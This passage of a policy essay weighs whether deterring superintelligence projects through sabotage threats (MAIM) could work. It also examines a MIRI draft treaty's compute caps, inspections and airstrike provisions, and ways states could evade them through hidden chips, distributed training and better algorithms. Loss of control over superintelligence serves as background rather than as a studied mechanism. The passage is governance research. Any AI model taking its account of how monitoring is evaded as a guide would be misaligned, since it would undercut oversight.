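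An escalation ladder may make the threat more credible. Abecassis suggests that a government can start with small attacks and escalate until its rival takes it seriously. Delaney makes a similar point and adds that starting low leaves time to negotiate. However, a government's willingness to launch small cyberattacks is weak evidence that it would bomb, and each step gives the rival time to harden its sites or hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack. That is true of denial, because a project can fail whoever sabotaged it, but an anonymous attack can't demonstrate a particular government's resolve.

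Norms also affect whether the threat is credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as unthinkable. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defense. They also say that norms will change once governments understand the danger, and give the example of MAD, which they say would have sounded absurd in 1930.

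The norm against attacking data centers has already weakened. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. But those wars were already under way, and nobody has shown that the attackers wanted to stop an AI project. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. By then MAIM would have lost much of its value as a way to keep the peace.

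### How much harm the threat has to do

Even a believable threat may be too small to deter a state. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it, because the program is gone either way, so the state might as well continue.

An invented example, which comes from none of these authors, makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 5, and staying out is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds, the state gets nothing and has still paid the 5. With *p* as the probability that sabotage succeeds, going ahead is worth on average:

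100 × (1 − *p*) − 5

Staying out is better only if the expected value of going ahead is less than 0, so denial alone deters the state only if sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If sabotage succeeds half the time, going ahead is worth 45, and the rival has to add a punishment worse than 45. That assumes the state is sure the punishment will come. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will dare to punish it, the punishment has to exceed 90.

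Staying out is also worth less if the rival may then build superintelligence. Suppose the state would lose 100 if the rival won, and the rival is just as likely to win if the state tries and fails as if it never tries.

| What the state expects if it doesn't succeed | Value of staying out | Success rate sabotage needs on its own | Punishment needed if sabotage succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
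| The rival holds back too | 0 | Above 95% | Above 45 |
| An even chance that the rival wins | −50 | Above about 97% | Above 70 |
| The rival certainly wins | −100 | Above 97.5% | Above 95 |

The required success rate hardly changes because it was already so high, but the punishment more than doubles. Under MAIM, the solution is to restrain both countries at once, so that each can expect the situation in the top row. That works only if each believes the other is holding back, which again raises the problem of monitoring.

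Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing in similar terms. In their table, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The two philosophers reject this picture, partly because a country can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

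Fear of the AI itself makes deterrence easier. If success in the invented example carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, the project would be worth −15 even without sabotage. Leaders who believed that would have reason not to pursue the project even without a threat, at least if they expected their rival not to pursue one either.

Abecassis concludes that where denial falls short, MAIM would have to threaten punishment, the top rung of its escalation ladder. A government whose rival attacks only its AI project can end the attacks by ending the project. If the rival bombs its ports or power stations, the government can't tell where the attacks will stop and may strike back before it loses more. A larger threat is also harder to believe, because a country that did that much harm to a nuclear power would have to expect similar harm in return. Making the threat large enough to meet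 the sixth condition therefore makes the fifth harder to meet.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals threaten intelligence recursions in particular, the state might choose a less risky method.

The first of these effects can be large. In the invented example, raising the project's cost from 5 to 20 lowers the success rate that sabotage needs from 95% to 80%. But the extra 15 also pays for protection, which makes sabotage less likely to reach even the lower rate. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would in practice pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe.

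### How leaders might weigh it

The example so far assumes a state that chooses the option with the best average outcome, but Abecassis thinks real governments may be more cautious, which favors MAIM. If sabotage succeeded 80% of the time, going ahead would still be worth 15 on average, but four projects in five would fail. Leaders who would have to explain an enormous wasted investment or a military crisis might well decide not to go ahead.

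He also gives reasons why they might not. Superintelligence is unlike anything leaders have faced, and fear or ambition could push them into risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do much of the work, and a government may let them continue for fear that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. Domestic politics can push either way. Delaney doubts that American voters care much about world dominance and expects them to want to avoid a nuclear war, but hawks could present any concession to Chinese threats as weakness. A president might avoid that charge by saying that the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

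Abecassis also says that leaders who don't know how well sabotage works or how close the rival is may hold back, or they may assume the worst and act first. He adds that neither China nor the United States seems content with the present balance. China wants to match or exceed the United States in science and technology, and many Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

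All of this assumes that the two governments take superintelligence seriously. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. A congressional commission had already recommended a Manhattan Project-scale program to build AI that equals people at every cognitive task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite both documents, still doubted in 2025 that a race to such AI had begun. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China seem skeptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The two governments' talks on "super intelligence" in 2026 reveal little about how seriously they take it, since Washington now uses the term for AI in general.

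Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried. They say that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. But preparing an attack takes much less conviction than ordering one. MAIM depends on leaders who believe in superintelligence strongly enough to risk a war over it, and the same belief would make them very hard to deter from building it.

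### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's December 2025 article assigns probabilities to a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power (meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power) if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

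Delaney describes the 25% result as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the first two steps already produce such a delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that both steps occur and the United States then gives way. The probabilities for all three steps are his personal judgments, and he notes that the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

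The estimate also leaves out the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce. If the threat of sabotage alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would not need to attack, and the second step would not occur as Delaney defines it. He mentions that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and to back down. But his 25% doesn't measure how likely that is, so it can't be used as the probability that MAIM works peacefully. He treats whether such a standoff could last for years or decades as a separate question, one that depends mainly on each country's ability to verify what the other is doing.

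## Moving the red line earlier: chips, data centers and a treaty

At the end of his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes moving the red line earlier, from what AI systems do to what developers need to build them, either advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power in data centers. These are large, physical and slow to build, which would make verification easier. MAIM lets advanced AI development proceed and tries to stop it near the end, whereas this kind of deterrence would prevent it altogether. Abecassis accepts that the change would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

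Abecassis's proposal is close to the one in Yudkowsky's TIME article, which combined a moratorium and the threat of airstrikes with a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The ceiling would fall as algorithms improved. MAIM has no comparable limit, and Abecassis would restore an early one. He leaves open whether a treaty should accompany it.

### The seven conditions again

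Abecassis doesn't assess his alternative against his own checklist. It does best on monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The largest data centers are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. The red line is easier to communicate too, since a number of chips is simpler to state than "fully automated research".

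An earlier red line makes denial more effective because the builder is further from superintelligence when sabotage begins. Sabotage that delays a project by six months may come too late if the project is close to superintelligence, but if the rival has only begun to build a chip factory, the same delay leaves plenty of time for another sabotage attempt or for negotiation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

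The political will to enforce an earlier red line is harder to muster, because crossing it looks less dangerous. A president who hesitated to bomb a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence would find it even harder to justify bombing a half-built factory. A red line at chip fabrication would also involve Taiwan, where the United States and China are already most likely to fight.

An earlier red line could either weaken or strengthen a state's motivation to cross it. A state that crosses an early line is still years from superintelligence, so it gains less by crossing on any particular day. But a state that stays behind the line must give up ordinary commercial and military uses of better AI, as well as the dangerous ones, for as long as the regime lasts. Moving the line earlier gives leaders more time to think but doesn't make them more responsive to consequences.

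The remaining condition is that nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing the red line. An early red line meets this condition only as long as building superintelligence takes a great many chips, and most of the later work on the proposal is about how long that will be true.

### Visibility, sabotage and breakout time

A month later, two of Abecassis's colleagues, Barnett and Scher (2025), cited his essay in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* when asking whether a standoff based on sabotage could last. They say this depends on how well states can see each other's AI projects (visibility), how well they can disrupt them (sabotage capability), and how long the breakout time is.

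States can change visibility, sabotage capability and breakout time. Visibility would rise if they let each other look, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights over their territory. Sabotage capability might fall over time, because victims learn from each attack what to repair. An early red line helps mainly by lengthening breakout time. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But they warn that once AIs can automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with few chips, and states might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying that a rival had deleted such a system looks difficult.

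Laboratories have to keep out terrorists, who might steal a model and use it to make a biological weapon. But a standoff based on sabotage requires that rival states can still get in, both to monitor the work and to wreck it. Barnett and Scher ask what the palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. Security that stops every criminal gang but lets in foreign intelligence services would be hard to design and harder to maintain, since hacking tools spread from states to criminals. Admitting official inspectors would avoid part of this problem, because a laboratory could then keep everyone else out.

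Barnett and Scher also doubt that a stable standoff would be enough. Even if the United States and China could promise not to seek dominance over each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. They favor an internationally agreed halt, which they roughly rate as having a low risk of both war and losing control of AI. They rate a standoff as having a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control.

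### The rules in the draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues published a full draft agreement for such a halt, with fifteen articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and together form its Executive Council. The draft caps the number of floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) used in training, and sets hardware limits relative to the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

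| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved techniques |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training | Below 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

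These limits are below the frontier of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

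The draft's red line comes later than the earliest one Abecassis suggested. It lets chip factories keep running if inspectors can track every AI chip from fabrication to its final site, and it lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues considered shutting the factories and destroying the chips, which would lengthen breakout time, but judged that monitoring could work and that the chips were worth keeping.

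The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can substitute for chips. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many sites to escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The coalition's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under observation. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

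The draft provides for checking the chips through resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Governments would check on the researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

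Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, which the host must allow within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, but the veto would leave each judging the other's compliance largely for itself, as under MAIM.

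### From a complaint to an airstrike

Enforcement begins when a member suspects another of cheating and demands an explanation within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

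This is much the same escalation ladder as MAIM's, with the addition of a written red line at the bottom and a stated way to end the attack. Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to the agreement. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. That might help with other countries, since a strike that a treaty permits is easier to defend at the United Nations, but it would help much less with the target. A government that has secretly broken the treaty's main rule may well break its promise not to retaliate, and if it has nuclear weapons, the attacker faces the same danger as under MAIM.

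A country that wants to leave the treaty has to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters first, and members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar penalties failed with North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

### Hidden chips and scattered training

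Cheating is a worry, and MIRI published a separate post on covert projects the day after the draft appeared. According to the draft's commentary, data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. The authors are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect great difficulty finding any with fewer than 100.

At the efficiency implied by their figures for sixteen chips, a site in the doubtful range with a thousand H100s would pass the 10²⁴ training limit in about twelve days. In a year it would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A determined state could therefore break the limit without much trouble. The gap between that limit and the computing needed for superintelligence protects everyone else, but nobody knows how large it is.

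A cheat could also do without a large site. Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so a developer can spread the work over many places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that this makes training harder to detect and to shut down. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) raises the problem for the sixteen-chip rule. Twenty sites with sixteen H100s each, costing about $10 million in all at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year if slow connections between them did not delay the work. In practice they would lose some speed, but a state could easily pay for more sites.

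The draft does forbid this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but such clusters are hard to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that regulators must design rules to detect and prevent such operations, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Most of these are ways to find insiders and buyers, since there is no large building for a satellite to photograph. They should work better against a company than against a government hiding its own program, because a government can falsify accounts and frighten whistleblowers.

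### Better algorithms and longer thinking

A fixed limit on training also weakens as algorithms improve. The draft assumes that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by MIRI's governance team, suggests it might fall to a sixtieth. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ operations to train today, it would come within the 10²⁴ limit after about six years at the slower rate and about twenty months at the faster one.

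The higher figure is for matching what a leading model can already do. A hidden team trying to reach a new level of ability might progress more slowly, and a ban on research should slow progress too. But the faster algorithms can improve, the more the agreement depends on that ban, and research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. Moving the line therefore leaves part of the monitoring problem that Abecassis hoped to escape.

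Another way around a training limit is to let a finished model think for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could "derail" regulation based on training. During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). Extra thinking helped less and less and eventually stopped helping, and models with more training scored higher for the same amount of thinking. He estimates that a model with a tenth of the training needs about 25 times as much thinking to keep up. However, his example from a test of graduate-level science questions compares 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text) with 111,300, a ratio of only about 14.

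On either figure, a model at the 10²⁴ limit could, by thinking longer, match a model trained with ten times the compute on some tasks, but probably not one trained with a thousand times the compute. The limit therefore has to include a margin for longer thinking. There is little data, and it mostly covers science and other tasks with checkable answers.

Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about a loop in which a model thinks at length and developers train the next model on its best answers. The cost of running a standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, so this kind of training data is getting very cheap to produce. He couldn't tell from public data whether companies had made the loop work. Under the draft, inspectors would review the data for any training run above 10²² operations, but producing that data could look much like ordinary use of an AI.

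A red line protects less the longer governments wait to draw it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AIs didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence themselves. Once AIs can, limits on training no longer suffice, and inspectors also have to watch what people do with existing models. According to the draft, that would probably be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

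### Whether threats or agreements come first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had considered and rejected moratoria in their original paper. They argued that a treaty would be ineffective without verification, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, and that states would break it without the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and prevent violations. In their view, MAIM provides the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, since states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason.

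This is a good objection to a moratorium that rests on promises, but it doesn't apply to the November draft, about half of which concerns verification and enforcement. By late 2025 the two sides had moved close together. Abecassis and his co-authors had included sabotage and airstrikes in a treaty, while Hendrycks and Khoja wanted inspections and were open to earlier red lines if one set at recursion proved too late.

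They still disagree about the order of steps. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with threats, while Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels and advance notice of large training runs follow, and binding limits come last. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles an early step in this sequence, and the two governments apparently set it up without threatening each other's laboratories. But neither had to give up much for it, so it is poor evidence that either would accept a ban on its most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues themselves say that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

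The two sides also want different things from a red line. MAIM would permit AI progress that doesn't threaten a rival. The draft would stop general progress for everyone, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control superintelligence. Its drafters acknowledge that this would forgo some of AI's benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. Someone who thinks the main danger is Chinese or American domination has little reason to accept all of that.

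### Restraint and resilience instead

The assurances that Abecassis left for later research are a large part of Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, and might cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence on Chinese AI, continued investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, including hardened data centers, stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery.

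Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy has a similar aim. It seeks to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race to advanced AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Part of the strategy is to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

Both strategies suit the world Mazarr expects, in which AI advances gradually and no single breakthrough decides everything. They require much less of governments than a treaty does, and Washington could begin on its own. They are weaker against a superintelligence that escapes control. Mazarr includes work on controlling AI under resilience, but nothing in his plan would stop a developer from building superintelligence before that work had succeeded.

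They also conflict with an early red line in practice. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. A government couldn't do that with data centers covered by the draft agreement, which requires members to gather their chips in declared sites and forbids them to conceal anything from each other's satellites, partly so that others can disable the chips if necessary.

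Mazarr's promise not to attack would fit better. The United States and China could each promise not to attack any declared site that stayed within the limits, which would give the other a reason to declare its sites and obey. The draft already rewards joining, since only members may buy AI chips or run large clusters. But it doesn't guarantee as plainly that members that follow the rules will be safe from attack.
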